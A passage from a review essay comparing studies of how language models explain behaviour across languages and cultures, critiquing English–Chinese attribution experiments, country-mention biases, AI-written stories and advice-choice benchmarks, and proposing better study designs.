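Yu and colleagues also studied the internal activity of five small models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from this activity whether a person in the story had acted intentionally, freely or knowingly, could have prevented the harm, or had a duty to prevent it. The probes were most accurate for intention and duty, reaching close to 90% in some models, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then altered the activity to strengthen or weaken each factor. Altering intention or duty moved the judgements in the expected direction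 in all five models. Altering the person's ability to prevent the harm had the least consistent effect.

These models track both sides of the contrast between Americans and Hindus, since intention is a fact about the person and duty comes with a role. A model that explains a nurse's kindness by her character has probably still registered her job. That fits the view that people everywhere know both kinds of explanation and differ in which comes to mind first. It also suggests that the choice of explanation could be easy to shift. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) reports that telling three open models about the context and goal of a social media message reduced their bias in attributing behaviour to the person or the situation.

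### A Western observer, another population or a polite assistant

Excusing a stranger's failure looks un-American, but success has to be considered as well. Simplified a good deal, the three candidates predict different combinations.

| | Explains a stranger's success by | Explains a stranger's failure by |
|---|---|---|
| Western observer | the person | the person |
| Observer who gives more weight to context | the situation | the situation |
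| Polite assistant | the person | the situation |

The overall tendency in *Talent or Luck?* matches the table's prediction for the polite assistant. So do the admiring view of the doctor and GPT-5.1's reluctance to blame users, though neither tests the table's predictions directly. An observer from a culture that emphasises context should also notice the easy questions and good luck behind a success, but on average the models gave these little weight.

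Individual models fit less neatly. Aya-Expanse resembles the observer who gives more weight to context, but the Llama results suggest that any small model might. Llama-3.3-70B is closer to the Western observer and, if anything, harder on failure than on success. Politeness learned in post-training can't be the whole explanation, because all three main models are trained assistants and would then have agreed more.

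Politeness is still the most plausible explanation for the overall pattern, but it is a guess. Testing it would require giving the same stories to a base model and to the assistant made from it, which none of these studies did. They also didn't ask people in several countries to explain the same strangers' successes and failures. The results are therefore decent evidence that models don't all explain behavior as a typical American observer would, but very weak evidence that they resemble any other group of people. The results may also understate how polite the models are, since a model that must choose between "she practised too little" and "the questions were too hard" can't phrase a criticism more gently.

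## Attribution tests in English and Chinese

Chinese-language and English-language newspapers explained the same murders differently, so a model that has learned from both might explain an event differently depending on the language of the question. To test this, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, the same questions in both languages. Both models gave more weight to the situation when asked in Chinese and to the person when asked in English. A few months later, Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, ran similar tests on eight newer models and found that language had no overall effect.

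Lu and colleagues used seven tasks from cultural psychology. Four measured how closely people identify with the groups they belong to, and three measured analytic and holistic thinking. For each task, they collected 100 answers in English and 100 in Chinese, resetting the model each time so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Nearly all the results are ratings or choices rather than written explanations.

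### Vignettes, cigarettes and kindergarteners

In the attribution task, the models read 12 vignettes (short accounts of what someone did) and rated how much the person's character and the situation had each caused the behaviour. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), a press release from Lu's university, gives the example of a colleague's mistake, which may be his own fault or the result of a heavy workload or unclear instructions. In Chinese, the models' ratings leaned more towards the situation than they did in English.

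The other two thinking tasks did not ask about causes. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) gives an example of each. In one, the models judged arguments that are valid but have absurd conclusions: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. The models rejected such arguments more often in Chinese than in English. This fits the idea that holistic thinkers rely on what they know about the world and analytic thinkers on formal logic. But the answer also depends on whether the respondent takes the question to be about validity or truth, and a slight difference in translation could easily affect that.

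In the third task, the models estimated how likely future changes were, such as two kindergarteners who fight becoming lovers as adults. They gave higher probabilities in Chinese, which fits a view of the world as always changing. The attribution task is the only one of the seven directly relevant to how a model would explain a failed exam.

### How large the effects were

Lu and Zhang told Dolan that their effects were medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. Psychologists usually express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the answers:

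$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{Chinese}} - \bar{x}_{\text{English}}}{s}$$

By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In a study of people, *s* reflects how much people differ from one another. Lu and colleagues compared repeated runs of one model, so their *s* reflects how much its answers to the same question vary. According to Sun and Wang, Lu and colleagues also set the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, to 0. The 100 answers in each language may therefore have been nearly identical, in which case even a tiny shift would look large.

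Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) found an extreme case in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, when they asked models how depressed a tired and distracted friend was. DeepSeek-V3 answered 40 out of 100 in all 200 runs in Chinese, but averaged 62.87 in English, about nine standard deviations higher. Human groups hardly ever differ by that much relative to the spread of their answers. The 23-point difference is not enormous in itself, but it equals so many standard deviations because DeepSeek's answers hardly varied.

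"Medium to large" therefore means that the language reliably changed what GPT-4 and ERNIE answered. Americans and Chinese people did not rate the vignettes for this study, so it doesn't show whether the change was as large as the difference between the two groups.

### Answers that depend on the situation

The researchers also examined the wording of the answers. In Chinese, the model was significantly more likely to write that the answer depends on the circumstances, and to give a range of scores instead of a single one. The wording is a little closer than the ratings to what a chatbot user sees, and this result resembles the finding that Koreans ruled out fewer facts in the detective story.

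Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 follows instructions less well in Chinese, of which it probably saw much less in training than English. A model that gives a range when the researcher wants a number has not quite followed the instructions. This explanation would be less convincing for ERNIE, whose main market is China.

### Slogans and a persona

To see whether the differences affect practical advice, Lu and colleagues asked GPT to help choose advertising slogans for products such as insurance and toothbrushes. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* quotes one slogan that reads "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." and another that promises to protect "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family slogan when asked in Chinese and the individual one when asked in English.

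But a company that asks for a slogan in Chinese probably wants to sell to Chinese customers, and a good American copywriter would take that into account too. The advertising test therefore shows that the language of a request affects the advice, but it is weak evidence about how the model "thinks". The vignettes may have the same problem, since a story in Chinese presumably takes place in China, where workloads or family duties may really differ.

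In a last set of tests, which they describe as exploratory, the researchers kept the questions in English but told the model that it was an average person born and living in China. Its answers became more holistic and closely resembled the ones it gave in Chinese. The model could therefore give both kinds of answers in English, as one would expect if models largely share their internal concepts across languages. Asking in Chinese may have worked much like the instruction, as a cue about whose answer to give.

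### Eight newer models

Sun and Wang tested four American and four Chinese models, including newer versions of GPT and ERNIE. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote 30 new vignettes based on published examples. The models rated four statements about the causes of the behaviour in each vignette, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were in Chinese than in English.

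| | Chinese minus English | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 0.567 | 0.540 |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | −0.025 | −0.021 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | −0.025 | −0.020 |
| ERNIE 4.5 (Baidu) | −0.175 | −0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | −0.183 | −0.190 |

The differences for Qwen, ERNIE and GPT were statistically significant. The average difference across all eight models was only 0.023 points, which was not significant (*p* = 0.25). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. Sun and Wang conclude that language has a minimal effect on attribution.

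The average is near zero partly because Qwen's large rise cancelled out the falls in ERNIE and GPT. Without Qwen, it would be −0.055. The five models that barely moved support the conclusion better than the average does.

Sun and Wang's effect sizes are also hard to compare with those of Hu and colleagues, the other study in this dispute that reports attribution ratings in both languages. Sun and Wang divided by the spread of ratings across different statements, which was about one point. Hu and colleagues divided by the spread across repeated runs, which was about 0.28 points for causes in the individual. Dividing GPT-4.1's shift of 0.183 by 0.28 would give a *d* of about 0.65, which counts as medium. The shifts labeled "medium to large" in one paper and "negligible" in the other could therefore be similar in points.

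### What the second study's score measures

Sun and Wang write in their appendix that a positive difference indicates higher scores with Chinese prompts. They don't specify there whether a higher score means more attribution to the person or to the situation, so the appendix doesn't show which way GPT's ratings moved.

The researchers seem to have calculated the score by averaging a model's agreement with all the statements, whether they named a cause in the person or in the situation. Thirty vignettes with four statements each make 120 ratings per language, and every difference in the table is a multiple of 1/120. Qwen's 0.567, for example, is 68/120, and GPT's −0.183 is −22/120. The reported *p*-values also fit a comparison of 120 pairs of ratings.

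If so, it could easily miss the very shift the study was looking for. Here are invented ratings for the student who failed her exam:

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| She is lazy | 5 | 3 |
| She has little ability | 5 | 3 |
| Her family needed her at home | 3 | 5 |
| The exam was unusually hard | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

This imaginary model has moved two points on every statement, from blaming the student to blaming her circumstances, but its average hasn't changed. A researcher can keep the changes from cancelling out by reversing the ratings of one kind of statement before averaging, so that a 7 becomes a 1. Sun and Wang don't mention reversing any ratings. If they didn't reverse any, GPT's −0.183 means only that it agreed slightly less with the statements as a whole in Chinese.

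Even if Sun and Wang did reverse some ratings, at least one of the three models must have moved against Lu and colleagues' prediction, because Qwen moved in the opposite direction from GPT and ERNIE. Sun and Wang have posted their data and prompts online, so separating the two kinds of statement would probably take an afternoon.

### Whether it refutes the first study

The instructions are also a problem. According to their appendix, Sun and Wang told the models to base their ratings solely on the scenario and not to assume unstated details, such as personality traits or environmental conditions. If a scenario lacked enough detail to judge a statement, the models had to choose the neutral rating of 4. But attribution largely consists of assuming unstated details. Someone who hears only that a student failed, and concludes that she is lazy or that her family needed her, is making an assumption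 the instructions forbid. A model that followed the instructions closely would give similar answers in any language.

The models also had to justify their ratings in 20 to 50 words, which Lu and colleagues had not required. Khan and colleagues found with application letters that asking for reasons can change a rating. Sun and Wang consider the requirement an improvement because it encourages more deliberate answers. They may be right, but users who ask a chatbot why a friend stopped calling don't usually ask it to deliberate first.

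Sun and Wang also describe their attribution task as telling the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both English and Chinese. Lu and colleagues had found that almost the same instruction made GPT's English answers resemble its Chinese ones, which would predict no difference between the two languages in this task. However, Sun and Wang also ran every experiment with a prompt without the persona and report that the results were not significantly different, which weakens this objection. The second prompt kept the task instructions, apparently including the rule about neutral ratings.

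Some of their other tasks measured something different from the originals. For example, they asked the models how likely various situations were to improve, instead of having them rate statements about loyalty to a group. Prompt language changed these ratings by only 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a sentence about how people often grow and change raised them by 0.165, about 30 times as much, so the ratings could change with the prompt even though its language had little effect.

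On the new syllogisms, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave the same answer in both languages about nine times out of ten. On predictions about relationships, GPT-4.1's ratings were 0.23 points higher in Chinese and Kimi's were 0.30 lower, but language had no overall effect. In a four-item picture task, the models chose overlapping circles to show how close people are, and only ERNIE's answers depended on the language.

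Sun and Wang's criticisms of the first study are serious too. By their count, it used 12 attribution vignettes, four syllogisms and four questions about change. A hundred runs show how a model answers those questions, but not how it would answer others. If the Chinese version of one vignette happens to make a person's job sound more demanding, the model will repeat the resulting difference in all hundred runs. Readers can't check for this because they can't see the vignettes.

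Two models are also too few to support a general claim about language models, as Lu and Zhang themselves told Dolan. Many of the original items come from published psychological scales, and the models' training data may have included both the scales and the usual Chinese and American results. This problem affects attribution least because, according to Sun and Wang, the items were not public.

They also object that psychological tests assume a respondent with a self and beliefs, which a model lacks. That would be a good reply to the claim that GPT-4 has a Chinese mind and an American one, but Lu and Zhang say that models reproduce patterns in their training text and don't possess a culture as people do. Whether the models in some sense believe their answers doesn't change what a user reads.

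*Nature Human Behaviour*, which published the first study, rejected the criticism on the grounds that it neither clarified the study nor challenged its conclusions enough. The second reason seems fair for attribution. Sun and Wang used different models, different vignettes and a score that may not measure attribution, so they haven't shown that the 2025 result was wrong for GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5. It would still be rash to assume that the result holds for later models, since nobody has shown that it does.

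### Machine culture

Hu and colleagues think much of this research compares models too closely with people. They attribute the apparent cultural patterns to the way a model processes text. In their account, training in many languages blends contradictory tendencies, small changes to a prompt alter the blend, and post-training covers it with the manner of a helpful assistant. They call the result "machine culture". They reject the view that a model has the culture of its developer's country or behaves like a bilingual person whose outlook changes with the language.

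In an attribution task, they told GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 about a person who kept turning up late while a team was working on an important project. The models rated ten possible reasons for the lateness, some about the individual and some about the group, on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average ratings across both models, with 100 runs per model in each language.

| | Individual causes | Collective causes | Gap |
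|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 4.74 | 2.93 | 1.81 |
| Chinese prompt | 4.68 | 3.05 | 1.63 |

Switching from English to Chinese moved both ratings in the same direction as the difference between Americans and East Asians, and both shifts were statistically significant (*d* = 0.23 and 0.34). But the switch narrowed the gap between the two ratings by only a tenth, and in both languages the models rated the latecomer as much more to blame than the team. For individual causes, only ERNIE's ratings changed with the language, from 4.84 in English to 4.66 in Chinese. GPT-4o's ratings of 4.65 and 4.70 did not differ significantly.

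The two versions of the story don't match exactly either. The latecomer is "Z" in English but "Xiao Li" in Chinese, a friendly way of referring to a younger colleague called Li. Z is late "consistently", while Xiao Li is late *jingchang*, which is closer to "often". Readers might well be a little kinder to Xiao Li than to Z as a result. With only one story and shifts of around a tenth of a point, these differences could account for the whole effect.

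The evidence for machine culture comes more from the other tasks. When pairing words, GPT-4o favoured relationships (a seagull with the sky) over categories (a seagull with a dog) more in Chinese (8.90) than in English (7.30), as expected of people. ERNIE did the opposite, scoring 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Averaging the two models gives almost equal scores for Chinese (7.10) and English (7.04), which hides two large effects in opposite directions. When describing a picture, the models also mentioned more background objects in English than in Chinese, although holistic attention to context was expected to be stronger in Chinese. Hu and colleagues suggest that English prompts simply make models more capable and wordy.

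These reversals are good evidence that a model does not switch between two complete ways of thinking, but weaker evidence that the differences don't come from human writing. People's results are also inconsistent, and a model could learn from Chinese text to mention circumstances in stories about colleagues without learning to pair seagulls with the sky. "Machine culture" explains little about the inconsistencies, because it is compatible with almost any pattern that doesn't match people's.

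All three sides think that training text shapes the models' answers, and none thinks that models hold cultural beliefs as people do. They disagree about whether the differences between languages are stable and whether those differences run in the same direction as the ones between people.

Tan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AI models as cultural beings*, come closer to the view that Hu and colleagues reject. They gave multiple-choice versions of established psychological scales to versions 3.5 and 4 of both ChatGPT and ERNIE's chatbot. The American and Chinese models largely reflected the norms, values and thinking of the countries their training data came from. The studies that found clear cultural patterns used older models than the studies that found few or mixed effects. Models may have become more alike as developers trained them on more of the same text, including text written by other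 models. But this is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their questions and instructions.

### Beyond attribution and beyond Chinese

Published studies comparing attribution across prompt languages seem to cover only English and Chinese. Hindi and Arabic would be obvious additions, Hindi because of Miller's results with Hindus. Dolan notes that the findings may not extend to either language.

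*Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares Japanese with English in models that process images. It concludes that output language and model size both affect whether a model shows a holistic or an analytic style. This gives the first study some support from another East Asian language, but it concerns attention to pictures rather than the attribution of causes.

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) supports the opposite conclusion. It compares how models and speakers of both languages interpret demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that". Chinese speakers switched more easily than English speakers to another person's point of view. In one condition, 86% of Chinese speakers chose the same interpretation, compared with 62.5% of English speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in four conditions differed by at most six percentage points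 between the languages, and in both languages the models' answers looked more like those of English speakers. The paper suggests that the models may reason in an English-oriented way even when they answer in Chinese.

That comparison includes human answers to the same questions in both languages, which none of the attribution studies has. Without them, Lu and colleagues can show that a model's answers shift in the Chinese direction, but not how those answers compare with people's. A model's explanations could become much more situational in Chinese and still be less situational than those of most Americans.

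### A study that could settle it

A better test would use many more vignettes, perhaps a hundred. Chinese writers would write half of them and American writers the other half, and translators would translate each into the other language, so that the translations aren't all in one language. The researchers would score causes in the person and in the situation separately, and release everything afterwards. Americans and Chinese people would rate the same vignettes in their own languages, and bilingual people would rate them in both. The bilinguals' answers would show how much switching languages alone changes a person's answers, which is the fairest comparison for a model.

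The prompts would also have to separate the language from the setting. Jia and colleagues did this for the question about the depressed friend by combining each language with instructions to answer as someone from China or the United States. GPT-4o rated the friend's depression higher in English than in Chinese (68.2 against 66.7), but lower for an American background than for a Chinese one (66.3 against 68.6). Language and stated culture had opposite effects, so using one as a substitute for the other would have given the wrong direction. However, all their prompts assigned a background, so none of the answers show how the model responds by default.

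*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* comes closer to what attribution research needs. It includes English prompts that name no country, and it changes the language while keeping the stated country of origin the same, as in "I am from India". The vignettes would need similar variations, with Z and Xiao Li each arriving late in both Shanghai and Chicago, in both languages.

Adding German and Hindi would help distinguish a cultural effect from the effect of using any language other than English. If models learn attributions from the people who write each language, Chinese and Hindi should make their answers more situational, and German should make little difference. If German has the same effect as Chinese, the more likely cause is that models are less fluent or decisive outside English. If the direction of the effect varies from model to model with no relation to what people do,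 Hu and colleagues are probably right.

The sample would need enough models to show whether their results agree. It should include GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, if they are still available, and some base models alongside the assistants made from them. The researchers should also ask each model for an open explanation before showing it any causes to rate, because a model's ratings could shift by a fifth of a point in Chinese even if it gives the same three reasons, in the same order, in both languages.

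## What models put into written explanations

When a user asks why a student failed, the model has to supply the causes itself, and it often adds examples and comparisons. Culture can affect the answer's local colour, such as a familiar exam, dish or place name, and its explanatory structure, meaning which causes it includes and how much weight it gives each. The invented answers below show every combination of the two (the Suneung is South Korea's university entrance exam).

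| | American colour | Korean colour |
|---|---|---|
| Cause in the student | She did badly in the SAT because she gives up too easily | She did badly in the Suneung because she gives up too easily |
| Cause in her circumstances | She did badly in the SAT because she was nursing her grandmother | She did badly in the Suneung because she was nursing her grandmother |

A reader in Seoul might recognise everything in the top right answer and still think that it misses the point. Local details, such as the name of an exam, are easy to change, so they are weak evidence about an explanation's structure. Unfortunately, most research on what models write is about these details.

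### Which country a model picks

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, asked eight models 1,320 questions about culture, in 24 languages. They typically asked what values shape family life "in region/place", and told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. Another model listed the countries in each answer, and was right about 98% of the time in a sample the researchers checked by hand. The researchers recorded only where the written answers were set.

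In 66% of cases on average, models chose a country where the prompt language is official. The rate ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o mini. It was highest in languages with little text online, reaching 83% in Assamese compared with 31% in English. Models also tended to mention a greater number of countries when prompted in languages with more text in Common Crawl (a rank correlation of 0.84).

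The table adds up the eight models' mentions of some other countries, leaving out prompts in a country's own official languages.

| | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Japan | 13,261 |
| United States | 9,518 |
| India | 3,940 |
| China | 3,908 |
| France | 3,203 |
| Germany | 2,122 |

Five of the eight models mentioned Japan more than the United States. GPT-4o mini and Command R mentioned the United States more, and Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned the two equally often. This table leaves out English prompts, which puts the United States at a disadvantage, but Japan was also ahead in English, with 2,893 mentions to 2,028. Japan's lead depended on the topic. The United States came first on geography and the economy, and Japan came third or fourth on politics and history.

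### Japan and the idea of a Western bias

Japan's lead in the models' examples is a problem for a simple account of Western bias, in which models treat the West as normal because they learn mostly from Western writing. If that account were right, we would expect the examples to come from the United States, Britain and France.

The web archive's skew towards rich countries doesn't explain why the models mentioned Japan about six times as often as Germany, because German is over-represented in the archive almost as much as Japanese.

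Japan's prominence probably owes more to what people write about Japan than to how much they write in Japanese. English-language books and websites often present Japan as a place with customs that need explaining, such as bowing or the tea ceremony. A Londoner asked to describe a place's greeting customs would surely choose Japan over another English city. If models have learned this habit, Japan's prominence reflects a rather Western view of culture as something that other people have. This is conjecture, but it would explain why Japan features so prominently on customs and less so on politics.

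A study of plain facts supports it to some extent. Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages, such as who the first president was or what the emergency phone number is. The questions named no country and did not tell the model to choose one. For each language other than English, the researchers calculated how much the answers leaned towards the United States:

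$$B_{US} = P_{\text{observed}} - P_{\text{expected}}$$

The first term is the share of answers that included the American one. The second is how often the American answer would also be correct where people speak the language. Indonesia's drinking age, for example, is 21, as in the United States, so answering 21 in Indonesian is not by itself a sign of bias. On average, 50% of answers included the American one, compared with an expected 26%, which gives a lean of 0.24. On questions about leisure and culture, the lean was only 0.07. Models thus seem to default to American institutions but draw their cultural examples from elsewhere.

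The favoured culture also varies by model. *CulTrace* (2025) traced which cultures models represent internally as they answer questions about particular countries. When a small Llama model got the country wrong, it tended to substitute Japan, even for questions about Algeria or Greece, while a small Gemma model tended to substitute the United States.

None of this suggests that models explain things as Japanese people do. A model can set an answer about family life in Kyoto and still attribute a family's happiness to its members' good character. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* found that models relied on an old stereotype when they gave advice for Japan, so frequent mentions of a country don't show that a model understands it.

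### How post-training changes the choice of country

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues also compared eight base models with the assistants made from them, in English only. They conclude that post-training sharply increases mentions of both Japan and the United States. The raw counts give some support to this, but on average the base models gave no usable answer to 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the assistants. The table therefore gives the average number of mentions per 100 usable answers.

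| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Japan | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| India | 13.6 | 7.0 |
| China | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| France | 4.9 | 1.8 |

With this correction, the American share hardly changes and Japan's nearly doubles. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs, while mentions of the United States fell in four of them even in the raw counts. On this measure, post-training made the models focus more on Japan but not, in general, on the United States.

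Mentions of China rose slightly overall. They increased from 134 to 642 in the three Chinese models, all from the Qwen family, but fell from 425 to 135 in the five American and French models. The developer's country did not predict models' positions on the map of values well, but it seems to matter here, and the difference appeared after pretraining.

The base models also had a different prompt, with worked examples that named two countries. The researchers discarded answers that merely repeated those countries. When they gave the same prompt to three of the assistants, Japan and the United States still tended to be the most common answers. The prompt is therefore unlikely to explain everything.

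The developer of the OLMo models releases versions from between the stages of post-training, and for some of these models most of the change came with training on example answers. In OLMo 3 7B, this step raised mentions of Japan from 35 to 395 and of the United States only from 186 to 212. In the older OLMo 2 7B, mentions of Japan rose from 64 to 130 and of the United States from 97 to 520. The same step therefore favoured different countries in two generations of models from one developer, which suggests that the particular example answers matter more than anything common to all post-training. *The Culture Funnel* (2026) argues that post-training compresses cultural signals because developers concentrate on reasoning and alignment at that stage. This could explain why models use a narrower range of examples, but it doesn't explain the shift towards Japan.

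Mor-Lan and colleagues found that post-training did increase the lean towards American facts. This is compatible with the result about Japan because their questions allowed several answers. An assistant that may choose Japan when it can name only one place adds America when it can name several. Assistants listed more answers than base models did, and the more a model's list grew, the more its American lean grew (a correlation of 0.95). For instance, when a user asked in Korean for the international phone code, one model gave Korea's and added those of the United States and Japan.

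The same tendency to list possibilities could lead an assistant to include a family duty among the reasons for a failed exam without giving it much weight, while a base model might give only one cause.

### Darts, wine and apartment prices

Models also have to invent their own analogies. In *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*, Baluta (2026) put 12 prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English, French, German, Italian, Romanian and Spanish, three times in each language. One prompt asked it to explain neural networks to an educated non-specialist. Claude compared the network's learning to throwing darts in German, recognising wines in Romanian, and estimating the price of an apartment in French. Baluta considers the analogies culturally resonant in each language but warns that they may also be stereotypes.

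This finding comes from one of the 12 prompts and three of the six languages, and one person judged the answers. Baluta doesn't give the analogies for English, Italian or Spanish, or report whether Claude used darts in all three German runs. If Claude picked at random from the same ten equally likely analogies in every language, three answers would still all be different 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). House prices are also a stock example in English-language machine learning courses, so they aren't especially French.

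Even if the analogies vary reliably with language, the differences are superficial, because darts, wine and apartment prices can all illustrate the same account of a network that makes a prediction, measures its error and adjusts.

Another prompt asked how to honour an elderly relative who had died. A Romanian Orthodox family might hold a memorial service called a *parastas*, give away food in the dead person's name and serve *coliva*, a dish of sweetened boiled wheat. Claude's Romanian answers mentioned none of these, and Baluta thinks they read like translations of an English template. But the Romanian answers opened with telling friends, neighbours and former colleagues about the death, and put the dead person's faith first when discussing the ceremony. The German answers opened with personal memories and mentioned religion in the middle of a list. The Romanian answers therefore lacked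 local customs but ordered their priorities slightly differently, which is closer to a difference in structure.

In the prompt most like a request for an explanation, the user said that some people had told them it would be better not to come, and asked what to do. A useful reply depends on why those people said so. In German, Claude asked for more information in all three runs. According to Baluta's results, it went straight to practical advice in Spanish, Italian and Romanian. However, the discussion later in the paper describes the Spanish reply as setting out several interpretations and asking for clarification. A second rater might have caught the inconsistency. The prompt is still good for future studies, since cultures differ in whether people think it proper to guess at someone else's motives.

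### One plot for 236 countries

Fiction is the clearest case of surface details changing while the structure stays the same. For *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, Rettberg and Wigers (2025) had GPT-4o mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries, using an English prompt that changed only the nationality. The Norwegian stories have fjords and forest spirits, and the Israeli and Palestinian ones have olive trees. But in nearly all of the 11,800 stories, someone lives in or returns to a small town, finds the community in trouble and solves the problem by reviving a tradition or organising an event.

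A plot implies an explanation, because something has to cause the trouble and end it. In these stories the trouble is often a drought, a property developer or young people who have forgotten the old ways, and one person solves it by bringing everybody together. The Ghanaian village and the American town recover for much the same reason.

Rettberg and Wigers suspected before they began that the model would impose American plots, and they compare the result to Hallmark films, a sentimental American genre. The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show that the stories' explanations of events are typically American. The causes of trouble are mostly outside the hero, and the solution depends on the community, which a psychologist might well call collectivist. The stories do show that a model can produce 236 sets of national symbols without explaining events in as many ways. However, they come from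 one small model and one prompt, and asking for a "potential Norwegian story" practically invites clichés.

### Reasons for choosing a piece of advice

Written justifications are closer to explanations than stories are, since they include "because" or an equivalent. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas about work, family, education and other subjects. Each dilemma came with ten pieces of advice, one for each of ten groups of countries in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. The models chose one piece of advice without seeing the group names and justified their choice. A model with no preference would choose each group's advice about 10% of the time.

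| | Average share of choices |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| English-speaking countries | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic advice most often, from 16.1% of the time for Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. No model chose advice for either of the bottom two groups more than 8.2% of the time. The order of the options made little difference. "Western" is again too broad a label, because the models chose advice for sub-Saharan Africa slightly more often than advice for the English-speaking countries.

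An OpenAI model wrote all the advice, and human reviewers checked that it was reasonable for each group. The "Nordic" options are therefore one model's portrayal of what a Dane or a Swede would recommend. If those options recommend consulting everyone and planning ahead, a polite assistant may choose them for reasons that have little to do with Nordic culture. But Wightman and colleagues, who used real people's survey answers, also found models closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians, so the preference probably doesn't come only from how the OpenAI model wrote the options.

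In their justifications, the models most often cited loyalty to family and other close groups (38% of justifications), achievement (37%), planning for the future (35%) and the good of the wider group (34%). They rarely cited gender equality (6%) or assertiveness (5%). Rahman and Salam compare these figures with a chance level of 11%, or one in nine, because GLOBE has nine dimensions of values. That level is too low, because the models cited at least two dimensions in about 88% of the justifications. An even spread would therefore put each dimension at 20% or more. The four leading values are still well above this level, but by less than the comparison suggests.

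Rahman and Salam did not directly test whether the justifications fit the choices, but there are some signs of a poor fit. They describe the Nordic advice as highly egalitarian, yet Anthropic's models, including the one that chose it most, were the most likely to cite power distance, the acceptance of unequal power. To account for this, Rahman and Salam call the same Nordic preference "still-hierarchical". Models that spread their choices over more groups did not cite a wider range of values (the correlation was −0.22). The most common pair of values was achievement and planning for the future, which could justify almost any sensible advice.

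These are only totals, however. Four out of five choices were not Nordic, and the mentions of hierarchy may have accompanied those choices. This would be fairly easy to test, because the OpenAI model also wrote a sentence about which values each piece of advice reflected. Someone could compare that sentence with the justification for each of the roughly 37,000 choices.

Even a perfect fit wouldn't show how these models explain events. "Talk to your sister first, because it keeps the family together" gives a reason to act but doesn't explain why the sister stopped calling.

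### Warmer answers in Hindi and Arabic

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that Claude is friendlier in some languages than in others. The reports were based on Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, which covers 309,815 conversations in 20 languages with three Claude models. The conversations come from two weeks in May, according to *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026). Claude labelled which of 339 values its replies expressed, and the researchers reduced these labels to four scales. They controlled for the task, the topic and the values users expressed.

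Claude differed most between languages on a scale from warmth to rigour. It was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more humour and more often praised people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. The four scales together capture only 15% of the variation in Claude's values. Anthropic doesn't yet know what causes the differences.

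The study measures Claude's manner and doesn't show which causes it names, though manner could easily affect that choice. Suppose a woman asks in Hindi why her brother failed his exam, and Claude, being warm, mentions poor teaching and leaves out laziness. Someone counting causes would find a situational explanation in Hindi, as Miller's work with Hindus predicts, even though Claude gave it out of kindness to the user. As with the attribution ratings, asking about a success as well would help to separate kindness from the pattern Miller found.

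### Counting the causes

Raj and colleagues used four listed causes. The natural next step is to let models write explanations freely, sort the causes they name into dispositional and situational ones, and do the same with explanations written by people from several cultures. A search of one large preprint archive found no study that did this. A psychology journal may have published one, but none of the work described so far cites it.

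If a chatbot lists eight possible reasons for a failed exam and two concern the student, its dispositional share is 25%. A person who gives only one reason has a share of 100% if it is "she's lazy" and zero if it is "her grandmother was ill". Much of this difference comes from the length of the chatbot's list. Comparing only the first reasons given would avoid this problem, although a polite assistant may list the unflattering ones last.

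Researchers should also replace the names of exams, people and places with neutral ones before anyone sorts the answers, so that coders judge only the causes. A coder who sees the word "Suneung" may expect a Korean explanation and therefore find one. Recording which causes never appear would also help. If Korean students often mention a duty to a relative and a model never does in a hundred answers, their explanations differ in structure, even if the model uses many Korean place names.

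## Attempts to make a model answer as another population would

If a chatbot never mentions a duty to a relative when it explains a failed exam, it may not have learned to explain failure that way, or it may do so only when prompted. A developer would have to fix the first problem with different training, but a user could fix the second by asking. There is some reason to expect the second. If a base model learns to imitate many characters, the chatbot's default answer comes from only one of them. GPT's English answers also became more holistic when Lu and colleagues told it that it was Chinese.

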